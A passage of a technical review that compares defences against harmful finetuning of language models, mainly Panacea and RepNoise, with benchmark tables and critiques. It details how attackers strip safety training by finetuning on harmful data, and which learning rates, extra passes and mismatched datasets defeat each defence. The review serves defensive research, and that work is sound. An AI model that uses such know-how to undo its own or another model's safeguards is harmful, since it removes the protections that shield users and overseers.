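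Putting the formula for $\varepsilon^*$ back into the objective shows what kind of weights it favours. To a first approximation, the training maximises

$$\lambda\rho\,\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert-g(w)$$

so it rewards a model for standing where the harmful loss is steep. Booster does the reverse and looks for places where it is flat. With the harmful loss $h(w)=w^2$, a starting weight of 2, $\lambda=5$ and a learning rate of 0.1, Booster's update moved the weight to 1.9. Leaving the customer's data aside, Panacea's update with $\rho=0.1$ is

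$$2+0.1\times5\times(4.2-4)=2.1$$

Increasing the weight by 0.1 raises the harmful loss by 0.41 when the weight starts at 2, and by 0.43 when it starts at 2.1. The aims differ because Booster prepares for a customer whose data will lower the harmful loss, whereas with Panacea the provider changes the weights last and wants that change to raise the harmful loss as much as possible.

The objective subtracts $h(w)$, so it rewards the model for predicting harmful answers well just before the correction. This is tolerable only because nobody uses the uncorrected model. The objective also measures the customer's loss at $w$ instead of $w+\varepsilon$, so it doesn't protect the customer's task from the final step. Panacea relies on that step being short and on the direction that increases the loss on harmful answers having little effect on the task. These assumptions have to be checked by experiment.

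### Results by harmful ratio, task and model

In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B on 5,000 refusals from BeaverTails and gave the defence 1,000 harmful examples. They then finetuned the model for 20 epochs on about 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful unless stated otherwise. These harmful examples also came from BeaverTails but didn't overlap with those given to the defence. Panacea used $\rho=1$ and $\lambda=0.001$.

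The table gives harmful scores in per cent after finetuning on GSM8K. The last column is accuracy on the task, averaged over the five harmful ratios.

| Method | Average | Clean | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 40.3 | 5.2 | 27.5 | 45.8 | 56.2 | 67.0 | 15.8 |
| Vaccine | 27.8 | 2.3 | 15.6 | 25.4 | 40.3 | 55.2 | 13.6 |
| RepNoise | 30.8 | 2.7 | 22.2 | 32.0 | 42.9 | 54.0 | 15.3 |
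| Booster | 39.6 | 4.6 | 21.0 | 42.3 | 60.7 | 69.3 | 17.3 |
| Antidote | 22.3 | 2.3 | 14.0 | 27.2 | 32.7 | 35.3 | 16.3 |
| Panacea | 19.1 | 1.8 | 9.9 | 20.1 | 29.1 | 34.8 | 16.2 |

Panacea roughly halved the average harmful score without lowering average accuracy. Its lead over Antidote, another repair applied after finetuning, was 7 points at a harmful-data ratio of 0.1 but only half a point at 0.2, which is well within the error of a test with 1,000 prompts. On clean data, which an honest customer would supply, accuracy fell slightly, from 16.4% to 15.0%.

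Booster did surprisingly badly in Wang and colleagues' tests. On the film-review task SST2, they measured a reduction from 55.5% to 49.5%, whereas the Booster paper reported one from 33.7% to 8.3% with the same model and harmful ratio. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the difference, because Tiansheng Huang, who led the work on Booster, Vaccine and Antidote, also co-wrote the Panacea paper. Wang and colleagues searched over Booster's settings and chose $\lambda=100$ with a simulated step of 0.01, far from its defaults, which also suggests that the best settings vary a lot.

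Panacea's benefit varied widely between tasks. AlpacaEval tests how well a model follows general instructions, and in AGNEWS the model sorts news articles into four categories.

| Task | Harmful score, ordinary | Harmful score, Panacea | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.8 | 20.1 | 16.2 | 16.7 |
| SST2 | 55.5 | 32.2 | 94.0 | 92.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 23.1 | 18.7 | 46.2 | 48.1 |
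| AGNEWS | 54.3 | 44.5 | 83.5 | 81.1 |

The improvement on AlpacaEval is about two more successful answers out of roughly a hundred questions. On AGNEWS, the corrected model still gave harmful answers to almost half of the harmful requests and was slightly worse at sorting news.

Results on other models were mostly better. With GSM8K as the task, Panacea lowered the harmful score from 37.8% to 10.7% on Gemma-2-9B and from 12.5% to 5.2% on Qwen2-7B. Its average harmful score across these two models and Llama-2-7B was 12.0%, compared with 32.0% for ordinary finetuning and 19.6% for Antidote. Antidote was more accurate, though, scoring 61.0% on Gemma against Panacea's 52.1%. Panacea also roughly halved the harmful score on the larger Llama-2-13B, from 36.2% to 17.8%.

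Wang and colleagues aligned all of those models themselves. A provider would normally start from a model with more thorough safety training. Panacea can be applied directly to such a model because it doesn't change the alignment stage. On Gemma-2-9B-It, Google's safety-trained version, the harmful score fell from 54.4% to 15.6%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat it fell only from 47.2% to 35.7%, and accuracy fell from 20.0% to 17.2%.

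### How much the final step does

Wang and colleagues tested where the protection comes from by training models with Panacea but leaving out the final perturbation. On GSM8K the harmful score rose back to 44.3%, nearly as high as with ordinary finetuning. The same happened on the other tasks and models. On Gemma, for instance, the score was 39.6% without the perturbation and 10.7% with it.

The training phase alone therefore gives no protection. The model learns the harmful examples about as thoroughly as it would have otherwise, and a single step of fixed length then has to undo that learning. On GSM8K, accuracy hardly changed between the two versions, which supports the assumption that the uphill direction has little to do with mathematics. On AGNEWS, the final step lowered accuracy by 2.7 points.

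The provider can also scale the finished perturbation up or down before adding it. The next table shows the effect on GSM8K, in per cent.

| Length relative to the default | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 42.5 | 32.9 | 20.1 | 12.9 | 8.3 | 2.1 |
| Accuracy | 16.0 | 17.8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 15.1 | 6.3 |

At 1.5 times the default length, the harmful score was 7 points lower and accuracy was no worse. This suggests that the default was too short for this model and task, which seems a more useful finding than the one Wang and colleagues draw from these numbers, that their perturbation is close to optimal. Stretching the perturbation requires no further training, so a provider could try several lengths for each customer, measure safety and accuracy at each, and deploy the best one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the best $\rho$ varies between datasets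 and models and may be nearer 2 in some cases.

With $\lambda$ ten times smaller than the default, the harmful score was 22.5% instead of 20.1%, so the reward for steepness appears to contribute little at normal settings. With $\lambda$ ten times larger, the harmful score dropped to 5.3%, but accuracy fell by about half, to 8.7%. Doubling the length of the final step achieved most of that reduction in harm with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

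A simpler method is to raise the harmful loss directly during finetuning, by maximising $\lambda h(w)-g(w)$ with no separate perturbation. Wang and colleagues tried five values of $\lambda$. The best usable one gave a harmful score of 39.1%, and the two largest produced models with no meaningful output. This method optimises one set of weights for two opposed aims, and $h$ has no upper limit. Panacea's fixed step length prevents $h$ from growing without limit.

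### Layers and cost

The perturbation consists of numbers spread over the model's layers, and summing their absolute values in each layer shows where the harmful loss is most sensitive. The sums were largest mainly in the earlier layers of Llama-2-7B and in the middle and final layers of Gemma-2-9B, while in Qwen2-7B they grew towards the last layer. Wang and colleagues interpret these sums as a measure of how much each layer matters for safety, and cite several studies of Llama-2 models that also found early or middle layers to be important.

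*SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared this ranking with others on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its own method scales each layer's weights up and down and counts how often the model then refuses harmless questions that contain alarming words. Only two of Panacea's top five layers were also in *SLDR*'s top five, and none were in the top five of T-Vaccine, the version of Vaccine that perturbs selected layers. *SLDR* also found that strengthening layer 13 made refusals more frequent, while strengthening the adjacent layer 12 made them rarer. A ranking by size alone cannot show this difference in direction. Panacea's ranking measures where a small change affects the prediction of harmful answers, and those may not be the layers that determine whether the model refuses.

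Each Panacea step computes three gradients, while ordinary finetuning computes one. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, finetuning took 0.42 hours instead of 0.17 and used no additional memory. Including alignment, the total was 1.00 hour for Panacea and 2.04 for Booster. But a provider aligns a model once and finetunes it for every customer, so on these figures Booster takes less total time from the sixth customer onwards.

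*Jailbreak to Protect* (Ham, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher overhead on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where Panacea took 18.2 minutes instead of 3.9 and 75 gigabytes of memory instead of 39. Both teams used NVIDIA A100 graphics cards, but different models and probably different code. LoRA keeps the number of trained weights small, so a well-written implementation shouldn't need twice the memory, but using LoRA evidently doesn't guarantee this.

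### Harm that remains

At the default harmful ratio, one in five answers to harmful requests was still harmful after the correction. The share rose to 49.4% at a ratio of 0.3 and 65.5% at 0.5. Panacea still beat Vaccine and RepNoise at these higher ratios, but no provider could release such a model. Wang and colleagues say they designed the method for uploads with a small fraction of harmful data.

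In most of these tests, the provider's harmful examples and the customer's came from the same collection, so the uphill direction on one was a good guide to the other. Wang and colleagues also tested an upload with harmful examples from a different collection, LLM-LAT, and measured the harmful score on AdvBench, a separate set of harmful requests. Panacea reduced the score from 74.62% to 11.73% at a ratio of 0.05, and from 84.81% to 41.73% at a ratio of 0.1.

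When the upload's harmful examples came from BeaverTails, the corrected model had scored only 1.54% on AdvBench at a ratio of 0.1. The mismatch between the provider's data and the customer's doesn't explain the whole difference, because the LLM-LAT examples also did far more damage before the correction. Ordinary finetuning on BeaverTails examples had produced a score of only 17.69% on the same test. The result still matters in practice because a provider can't choose how damaging an upload's harmful examples are, and here doubling their share was enough to make the correction inadequate.

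Panacea requires a harmful dataset and control of the final weights. There is no reason to expect its correction to survive another round of finetuning by someone else. All the experiments used LoRA on models with at most 13 billion weights.

### Removing a harmful component, pruning and projection

While preparing the final version of their paper, Wang and colleagues found a similar earlier method, Security Vectors, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2024. The provider first trains a small removable component, the security vector, that makes the model comply with harmful requests. It keeps this component active but frozen while training on the customer's data. Because the model already predicts harmful answers well, it learns little from the harmful examples. The provider then removes the component. Panacea instead computes its perturbation during finetuning and chooses the direction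 that raises the harmful loss most. Removing a security vector should also raise the harmful loss, but not necessarily by as much as possible.

Ham and colleagues studied why such a component helps. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests and compared its gradients with those of the original model. They measured damage to safety by how far each gradient pointed along or against the direction in which safety training changes the weights. In the first 16 layers, finetuning on either harmful examples or mathematics pushed the original model against that direction, but the push was close to zero in the compliant model. The compliant model's gradients on mathematics in the later layers were about as large as the original's, so it could still learn the customer's task.

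Antidote waits until finetuning is over and then sets some weights to zero. It scores weight $j$ by its size and by the size of the inputs that pass through it when the model reads harmful examples:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{X\in D}|w_j|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert$$

Here $D$ is the provider's harmful dataset and $X_j$ is the input to the weight. A weight of 0.5 whose inputs have size 4 scores 2.0, while a weight of 1.5 whose inputs have size 0.2 scores 0.3. Antidote removes a fixed fraction of the weights, those with the highest scores. Huang and colleagues wanted a defence that doesn't depend on the customer's training settings, so Antidote works the same way however the harmful behaviour got into the model. The weakness is that a weight can be important for harmful text because it is important for all text.

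In their own tests, on Llama-2-7B and SST2 with up to half of the data harmful, Antidote lowered the average harmful score from 73.5% to 60.9% and accuracy from 95.0% to 93.1%. The harmful scores were high partly because the model was poorly aligned to begin with, and its harmful score was 52.3% even after finetuning on clean data.

Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues published in 2024, keeps only the part of the customer's weight update that lies within a subspace associated with safety alignment. The choice of subspace relies on prior knowledge about where safety lies in the weights, whereas Panacea computes a new direction for each customer. Wang and colleagues compared repairs on three models with existing safety training. Safe LoRA did not reduce the average harmful score, which was 44.5% compared with 43.5% with no defence, while Antidote reduced it to 30.5% and Panacea to 23.7%.

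### Panacea in other researchers' tests

The same methods ranked differently when Ham and colleagues tested them. They finetuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K mixed with harmful examples from BeaverTails, and gave the provider harmful examples from the LLM-LAT collection, so the two sets of harmful examples came from different sources. The table gives harmful scores in per cent, averaged over three runs.

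| Method | Clean | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 33.0 | 75.2 | 79.1 | 80.7 | 81.0 |
| Security Vectors | 24.3 | 22.1 | 22.8 | 25.3 | 23.9 |
| Safe LoRA | 20.0 | 26.6 | 31.7 | 41.6 | 53.2 |
| Antidote | 22.2 | 27.2 | 45.4 | 49.8 | 58.1 |
| Panacea | 19.9 | 36.2 | 47.4 | 52.5 | 64.2 |
| Ham and colleagues' method | 8.7 | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.8 |

Panacea had the highest harmful score of the four older defences whenever the upload contained harmful data. Its score also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points at a ratio of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for Security Vectors. This may be because the final perturbation comes from a single batch of harmful examples, so an unrepresentative last batch could send the correction in a poor direction. Averaging the gradient over many batches before the final step would be easy to try.

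Security Vectors gave nearly the same score regardless of how much of the upload was harmful, which fits how the two methods differ. With a security vector in place, the model learns little from harmful examples, so adding more of them does little extra damage. Panacea lets the model learn from all of them and then changes its weights by a fixed amount, which is less likely to be enough when there is more to undo. Ham and colleagues' own method keeps the removable harmful component and adds a second one trained to restore refusals.

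Panacea did worse than ordinary finetuning on some larger uploads. At a harmful ratio of 0.1, its harmful score was 81.9% with 1,500 examples and 88.3% with 2,000, compared with 77.0% and 79.3% for ordinary finetuning. With 2,500 examples it did better again, at 62.9% against 80.0%. These jumps look like instability rather than a trend, but they mean that a provider could apply the correction and end up with a more harmful model.

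Zhang and colleagues tested Panacea on four newer models, with SST2 as the task and a harmful ratio of 0.1. They used a different moderation model, Llama Guard, to judge the answers in these tests.

| Model | No defence | Antidote | Panacea | Accuracy, Antidote | Accuracy, Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.4 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 84.8 | 89.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.4 | 0.8 | 5.6 | 88.3 | 91.4 |
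| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 93.2 | 94.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 49.4 | 7.1 | 37.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |

Antidote was safer on every model, and Panacea was more accurate on three of them. Part of this difference comes from where each method sits on the trade-off between safety and accuracy. Pruning more weights or using a larger perturbation lowers both the harmful score and the accuracy. Huang and colleagues pruned 20% of the weights by default, while Wang and colleagues set Antidote to prune 1% when they compared it with Panacea. A fair comparison would tune each method to the same accuracy and then compare the harmful scores. The two methods happened to have the same accuracy on Mistral, and that result strongly favours Antidote.

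On Llama-3, Panacea was no better than leaving the model unchanged. When Zhang and colleagues finetuned Llama-3.1 on AlpacaEval, Panacea was worse, with a harmful score of 8.1% against 4.7% without it. When the task was mathematics, Panacea lowered Llama-3.1's harmful score from 12.3% to 5.9% and raised its accuracy from 72.1% to 75.3%.

Both teams were promoting their own methods and had less incentive to find good settings for Panacea. Wang and colleagues likewise had less incentive to find good settings for Safe LoRA, which didn't help in their test but cut the harmful score from 75.2% to 26.6% in Ham and colleagues' test. Still, two independent groups found Panacea less safe than Antidote in nearly all their tests with contaminated data, so Wang and colleagues' ranking of the two doesn't seem to apply outside their own experiments. Panacea does reduce harmfulness in most settings, but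 the reduction is smaller and less reliable than the original results suggest.

All of these tests fixed the harmful data in advance. A search found no adaptive attack on Panacea, in which the customer knows about the correction and chooses the upload accordingly. The closest evidence comes from *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), which reports on a different repair to the weights after finetuning. That repair restored refusals on four models under the standard training configuration. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, it weakened under ordinary changes to the training settings and failed against an adaptive attack. A detector meant to flag failed repairs missed most of them on that model.

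## RepNoise: removing harmful information from representations

Panacea's correction is useful only while the provider controls the weights. RepNoise is for developers who are about to publish a model or who fear that someone will steal it. Ordinary safety training seems to leave a model's harmful abilities in place, so Rosati and colleagues try to remove the harmful information from the model's representations before release. They aim to leave little that an attacker with the weights could recover.

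### What a successful defence has to do

In an earlier paper, *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), Rosati and several of the same co-authors defined success as immunising a model, meaning that it meets four conditions: resistance, stability, generalisation and trainability.

Resistance limits what harmful finetuning can achieve. The defender chooses a measure of harmfulness $f$ and the highest score it will accept, $\phi$. If $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps of harmful finetuning, the model has strong resistance when

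$$f(\theta_t) \le \phi \quad \text{for every } t$$

so no amount of training makes it harmful. Weak resistance only requires the score to stay below $\phi$ for more steps than the attacker can afford.

Stability means that the model does harmless tasks about as well as before, and that the defence hasn't made it easier to misuse in other ways. Generalisation means that the defence holds against harmful examples it was not trained on. These may be new examples of the same kind of harm or examples of a different kind, which are much harder to defend against. Trainability means that people can still finetune the model on harmless data about as quickly as before. Trainability is optional, since a model that nobody can finetune is still protected, but without it honest users would have a reason to break the defence.

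The same paper recommends setting $\phi$ to the harmfulness of the safety-aligned model before any attack. It also considers a weaker standard, which only requires the defended model to end up less harmful than an undefended one, but doesn't regard this as an actual defence. It also recommends testing learning rates up to those that ruin the model and trying adaptive attacks.

These conditions are still in use. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests a newer defence, BECON, for resistance, utility and trainability. It concludes that BECON slows harmful finetuning without preventing it, which counts as weak resistance.

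### The argument from information

Let $X$ be a harmful text, $Z$ its representation inside the model, and $Y$ the words that the model predicts from $Z$. The mutual information between $X$ and $Z$ measures how much the representation reveals about the text:

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z)$$

Here $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the text beforehand, and $H(X \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty left once $Z$ is known. If the text is equally likely to be any of four candidates, $H(X)$ is 2 bits. A representation that reveals only which of two pairs the text belongs to leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Noise unrelated to the text has zero mutual information with it.

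To connect this with finetuning, Rosati and colleagues borrow a formula from a 2019 study by Achille and colleagues, who asked how easily a network trained on one task can learn another. With $h$ for the harmful loss, the probability that training moves the model from its released weights $\theta_0$ to harmful weights $\theta^*$ is, in simplified form,

$$p(\theta^* \mid \theta_0) \approx e^{-[h(\theta^*) - h(\theta_0)]} \int_{\theta_0}^{\theta^*} e^{-\int_0^{t^*} \nabla h(\theta_t)\, dt}\, d\theta_t$$

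The factor in front depends on the gap between the two losses. The integral adds up the training paths between the two sets of weights, and Rosati and colleagues treat paths with large gradients as harder to follow. The defender can change only $\theta_0$. The argument for how to change it runs as follows:

1. Raising the harmful loss at $\theta_0$ widens the gap that training has to close, and makes the gradients along the way larger. Both should make harmful weights harder to reach.
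2. By an earlier theorem, raising the loss also lowers $I(Z;Y)$, the information that the representation gives about the harmful answer.
3. The model computes $Y$ from $Z$, so its output cannot contain more information about the text than the representation does: $I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z)$.
4. Lowering $I(X;Z)$ therefore also limits what can reach the output, and the best weights to release are those that make $I(X;Z)$ on harmful text as small as possible.

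The inequality in step 3 also explains why a defender shouldn't simply raise the harmful loss. $I(X;Y)$ can be low while $I(X;Z)$ stays high. A model can learn to give harmful answers a low probability by changing only its last few layers, which turn representations into words. The earlier layers would still represent harmful text as before, and an attacker would only have to retrain the last few.

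Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is approximate. They drop terms for random fluctuations during training and set to zero a term that describes how gradients spread out or converge around a path, although they accept that this term might play a major role. In their conference slides, they add that RepNoise is not an optimal way to minimise the probability, and that researchers' understanding of training dynamics is still very limited.

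Other steps in the argument are also doubtful. Suppose the harmful loss at $\theta^*$ is 1. Raising the loss at $\theta_0$ from 2 to 4 increases the front factor, as printed, from $e^1 \approx 2.7$ to $e^3 \approx 20$. This makes finetuning more likely to reach harmful weights, when the argument requires it to be less likely. A high loss also doesn't guarantee large gradients, because on a plateau the loss is high and the gradient is close to zero. Nor is it obvious that large gradients protect a model, since Booster and *Antibody* flatten the harmful loss so that harmful examples produce small gradients. It is probably best to treat the theory as motivation for RepNoise and judge the method by its experiments.

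### The three-part loss

RepNoise trains the model on a loss with three parts:

$$\ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\, \ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\, \ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The stability term is the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text, and it preserves the model's abilities. The ascent term is the harmful loss with a minus sign, so that training raises it. The noise term measures how far the representations of harmful text are from Gaussian noise, which is random numbers drawn from a bell curve.

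In the theory, the noise term is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Computing it requires a formula for the distribution of harmful representations, but the defender has only samples, which are the activations that particular texts produce. Also, a network with no randomness always gives the same activations for the same text, so the distribution for that text is a single point, and its KL divergence from a Gaussian is infinite.

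Rosati and colleagues therefore use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of samples directly. For activations $z$ and noise samples $n$, its square is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(z, z')} + \overline{k(n, n')} - 2\,\overline{k(z, n)}, \qquad k(a,b) = e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2 / 2s^2}$$

where each bar is an average over pairs. The function $k$ is close to 1 for two points near each other and close to 0 for two points far apart, and the width $s$ sets what counts as near. RepNoise combines several such functions.

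Suppose each activation is a single number, $s = 1$, and the noise samples are $-1$ and $1$. If two harmful texts both have an activation of 3, $\text{MMD}^2$ is about 1.43. If training moves one activation to $-1$ and the other to $1$, $\text{MMD}^2$ falls to zero.

Harmful information left in any layer might help an attacker, so RepNoise applies the noise and ascent terms at all $K$ layers:

$$\ell_{\text{stability}} + \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K} \text{MMD}(a_l, n) - \beta \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K} \ell^{\,l}_{\text{ascent}}\right)$$

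For the ascent term, RepNoise feeds each layer's activations $a_l$ into the output head, the final matrix that turns activations into word probabilities, and computes the harmful loss as if the model ended there. It takes the activations from each layer's feedforward block before the layer adds them to the running total it passes on, because after that addition they are too similar to the previous layer's. The harmful loss has no upper limit, so RepNoise takes its logarithm to stop it from dominating the other loss terms.

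RepNoise also needs paired data, with both a harmful answer and a safe one for each harmful question. It excludes the words that the two versions share, mainly the question, from the noise and ascent terms. Otherwise training would damage the model's understanding of the questions it has to refuse.

### Resistance on Llama-2

For the main tests, Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise to Llama-2-7B-chat in one pass over 10,000 pairs from BeaverTails. They then finetuned the model on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates and asked it harmful questions it had not seen. The table gives the average harmfulness of the answers after each attack, rated from 0 to 1 by their own classifier. Every model in the table scored 0.05 before the attacks.

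| Defence | Low rate, 1,000 | Low rate, 10,000 | Middle rate, 1,000 | Middle rate, 10,000 | High rate, 1,000 | High rate, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| More refusal training | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Stability and ascent, output only | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Vaccine | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
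| Security Vectors | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

At the lowest learning rate, 10,000 harmful examples raised the undefended model's harmfulness to 0.74 and the RepNoise model's to 0.12. No other defence was effective across the whole table. Security Vectors did slightly better against the weakest attacks, but it requires the defender to control the finetuning. A language-model judge's ratings broadly matched the classifier's. After the strongest of these attacks, the undefended model's answers were rated 4.27 on a scale from 1 to 5 and the RepNoise model's 1.81, compared with 1.23 for the original model.

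The threshold recommended in the immunisation paper would make 0.05 the highest acceptable harmfulness score. All six of RepNoise's scores after an attack are slightly above that, but far below the undefended model's.

These tests gave the defender an unrealistic advantage, because the defence and the attack used the same examples. Rosati and colleagues tested whether this mattered by withholding five categories of harm (crime, privacy, toxic content, violence and sexually explicit content) from the defence and then attacking with 1,000 examples from those categories. Harmfulness stayed between 0.00 and 0.14, compared with 0.40 to 0.81 for the undefended model. When they defended with 5,000 examples and attacked with 5,000 others, harmfulness didn't exceed 0.12. Within BeaverTails, then, RepNoise does not depend on training with the attacker's examples.

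RepNoise also worked when the attacker trained the model to continue toxic passages of text. Four passes over 351 examples raised the undefended model's toxicity from 0.24 to between 0.40 and 0.74, depending on the learning rate. The RepNoise model began at 0.17 and finished at 0.07 or less.

The researchers repeated the BeaverTails attacks on Llama-2-13B-chat and four Qwen 1.5 models, choosing new settings for each model family, and no score rose above 0.12. But they note that very low scores often came from models that had stopped producing sensible text. When asked about stealing corn from the roadside, for example, an attacked Qwen model produced incoherent text about corn. In a wider sweep on Llama-2-7B-chat, the RepNoise model scored 0.00 at two learning rates because its output was no longer fluent, while the undefended model scored above 0.70. A model that breaks under attack is of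 little use to the attacker, so this still counts as protection, but it doesn't mean that the model still refuses harmful requests.

Removing parts of the method shows how much each one contributes.

| Version | Low rate, 1,000 | High rate, 1,000 | High rate, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| No noise term | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| No ascent term | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
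| No masking of shared words | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| No layer-by-layer ascent | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The noise term matters mainly against longer or stronger attacks. Without the ascent term, it left the model with a higher harmfulness score after the weakest attack than the undefended model, which scored 0.47. Rosati and colleagues suggest that noise alone may remove irrelevant detail from the representations, which could make the harmful task easier to learn.

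### Effects on ordinary use

RepNoise barely changed the model's scores on standard tests of ability, including MMLU (general knowledge), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), ARC (school science) and TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions). In their survey, Li and colleagues describe the difference from the undefended model as virtually nil.

A model defended with RepNoise can still learn harmless tasks. Rosati and colleagues tested this with tasks that Llama-2 does poorly without training, such as turning a description of a video game into a structured record. The defended model learned this task from about 5,100 training examples, roughly half as many as the larger harmful attack used, so its resistance to harmful data isn't just a general slowness to learn.

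RepNoise had a larger effect on over-refusal, which the ability tests don't measure. On safe XSTest prompts, which only sound dangerous, full compliance fell from 88.1% to 71.4%. Most of the change came from partial refusals, in which the model answers but adds objections. These rose from 4.0% to 17.3%. Rosati and colleagues call the increase in refusals small, but a user would probably notice it. In a test with 64 cases, they found no sign that RepNoise made the model more vulnerable to prompts designed to get around refusals.

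Rosati and colleagues state that RepNoise defends against accidental damage from benign finetuning, but these results are also less favourable than their description. Training on Alpaca raised the undefended model's harmfulness from 1.02 to 1.68 on the five-point scale, and the RepNoise model's from 1.16 to 2.13. After training on the ten identity-shift examples, the RepNoise model reached 3.4 and the undefended model 4.2. These runs used different RepNoise settings from the main tests, so the main model might have done better or worse.

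### Attacks and settings that defeat it

The RepNoise paper's appendices report several ways the protection fails. With 10,000 examples and a learning rate about four times the highest in the main table, the attacked RepNoise model reached a harmfulness of 0.74, the same as an undefended model. At the highest rate in the table, a second pass over the data also defeated the protection.

Rosati and colleagues report that one pass of the stronger attack takes 26 minutes on four rented graphics cards, which together cost 1.40 Canadian dollars an hour. Even with the second pass, the attack would take less than an hour and cost less than 1.40 dollars. Almost any attacker could afford that, so RepNoise doesn't provide even weak resistance here.

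RepNoise also failed when the attack data differed modestly from the defence data. HEx-PHI, the collection of harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues' experiments, resembles BeaverTails but differs in its sources, formatting and some categories, including malware. When Rosati and colleagues defended the model with BeaverTails, an attack with 100 HEx-PHI examples raised harmfulness to 0.74, while one with 100 BeaverTails examples produced only 0.06. The 0.06 probably overstates the protection, because in another test 100 BeaverTails examples barely affected the undefended model either. Adding the other 230 HEx-PHI examples to the defence data reduced harmfulness after the HEx-PHI attack to 0.01.

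Protection did not transfer from question answering to toxic text. A model defended with BeaverTails and attacked with toxic passages scored between 0.63 and 0.68. At the lowest learning rate, this was worse than the 0.40 scored by an undefended model. The developer would therefore have to collect examples from every domain of harm an attacker might choose.

RepNoise is also very sensitive to its own settings. Against the strongest attack in the main table, the chosen settings gave 0.12. Doubling the defence's learning rate raised this to 0.74, and training the defence for two passes raised it to 0.78. Multiplying $\beta$ by ten gave 0.38, and dividing it by ten gave 0.75.

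Even the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines details such as the order of the data, affected the results. Rosati and colleagues list scores of 0.11, 0.75 and 0.77 for three seeds under that attack. Elsewhere in the appendices they describe the third seed as unusually resistant, which contradicts its score of 0.77. The main results all come from the first seed. They did not choose it for its results, but they used it while searching for the other settings. A developer could train several versions with different seeds and release the most resistant one, but would need a wide range of test attacks to identify it.

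The need for paired data is another drawback. Rosati and colleagues used Llama-2 to generate a refusal for each harmful question, then used their classifier to check that the refusal was safe. With only 1,000 pairs, the defence failed against most attacks, and with 2,500 it failed only against the strongest. RepNoise also needs a model that already has safety training. On the plain Llama-2-7B, it reduced harmfulness from 0.58 to 0.08, but finetuning on 10,000 examples then raised harmfulness to at least 0.63.

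The paper's claims became more modest as it was revised. Rosati and colleagues posted four versions between May and October 2024. One version is titled *Representation noising prevents harmful fine-tuning on LLMs*, while the final listing describes RepNoise only as "A Defence Mechanism Against Harmful Finetuning". The final abstract also includes the limitation that RepNoise remains ineffective in some areas, which is missing from the abstract under the stronger title. A slide from the conference presentation has the warning that RepNoise "Can be Broken!"

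### How deep the change goes

Rosati and colleagues attribute the resistance to RepNoise removing harmful information from all the layers, not only the last few. To test this, they froze parts of the 32-layer model while applying RepNoise, then attacked the model. Scores are again average harmfulness.

| Frozen during the defence | Low rate, 1,000 | Low rate, 10,000 | Middle rate, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
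| Nothing | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Output head | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Last layer | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Layers 20–31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Layers 10–20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Layers 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The model had no protection when the earliest layers were frozen. Freezing the late layers made almost no difference, which fits the claim that the important changes happen early. However, freezing only the last layer gave 0.67 in the longer attack, while freezing the last dozen or so gave 0.13. This is hard to reconcile with the other results, but it may be chance, given how much the results vary with the seed. The same sensitivity weakens the main comparison, because Rosati and colleagues don't report searching for new settings after freezing layers, and settings that suit the full method may not suit a partly frozen one.

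They also measured the probability each layer assigns to harmful text, by applying the output head to the layer's activations on 100 harmful and 100 harmless samples. Raising the harmful loss at the output alone reduced this probability mostly in the last layers, whereas RepNoise reduced it fairly evenly across all layers. RepNoise's ascent term optimises almost exactly this quantity at every layer, so the result confirms that the training did what it was meant to do, but is weak evidence about why the model resists attack.

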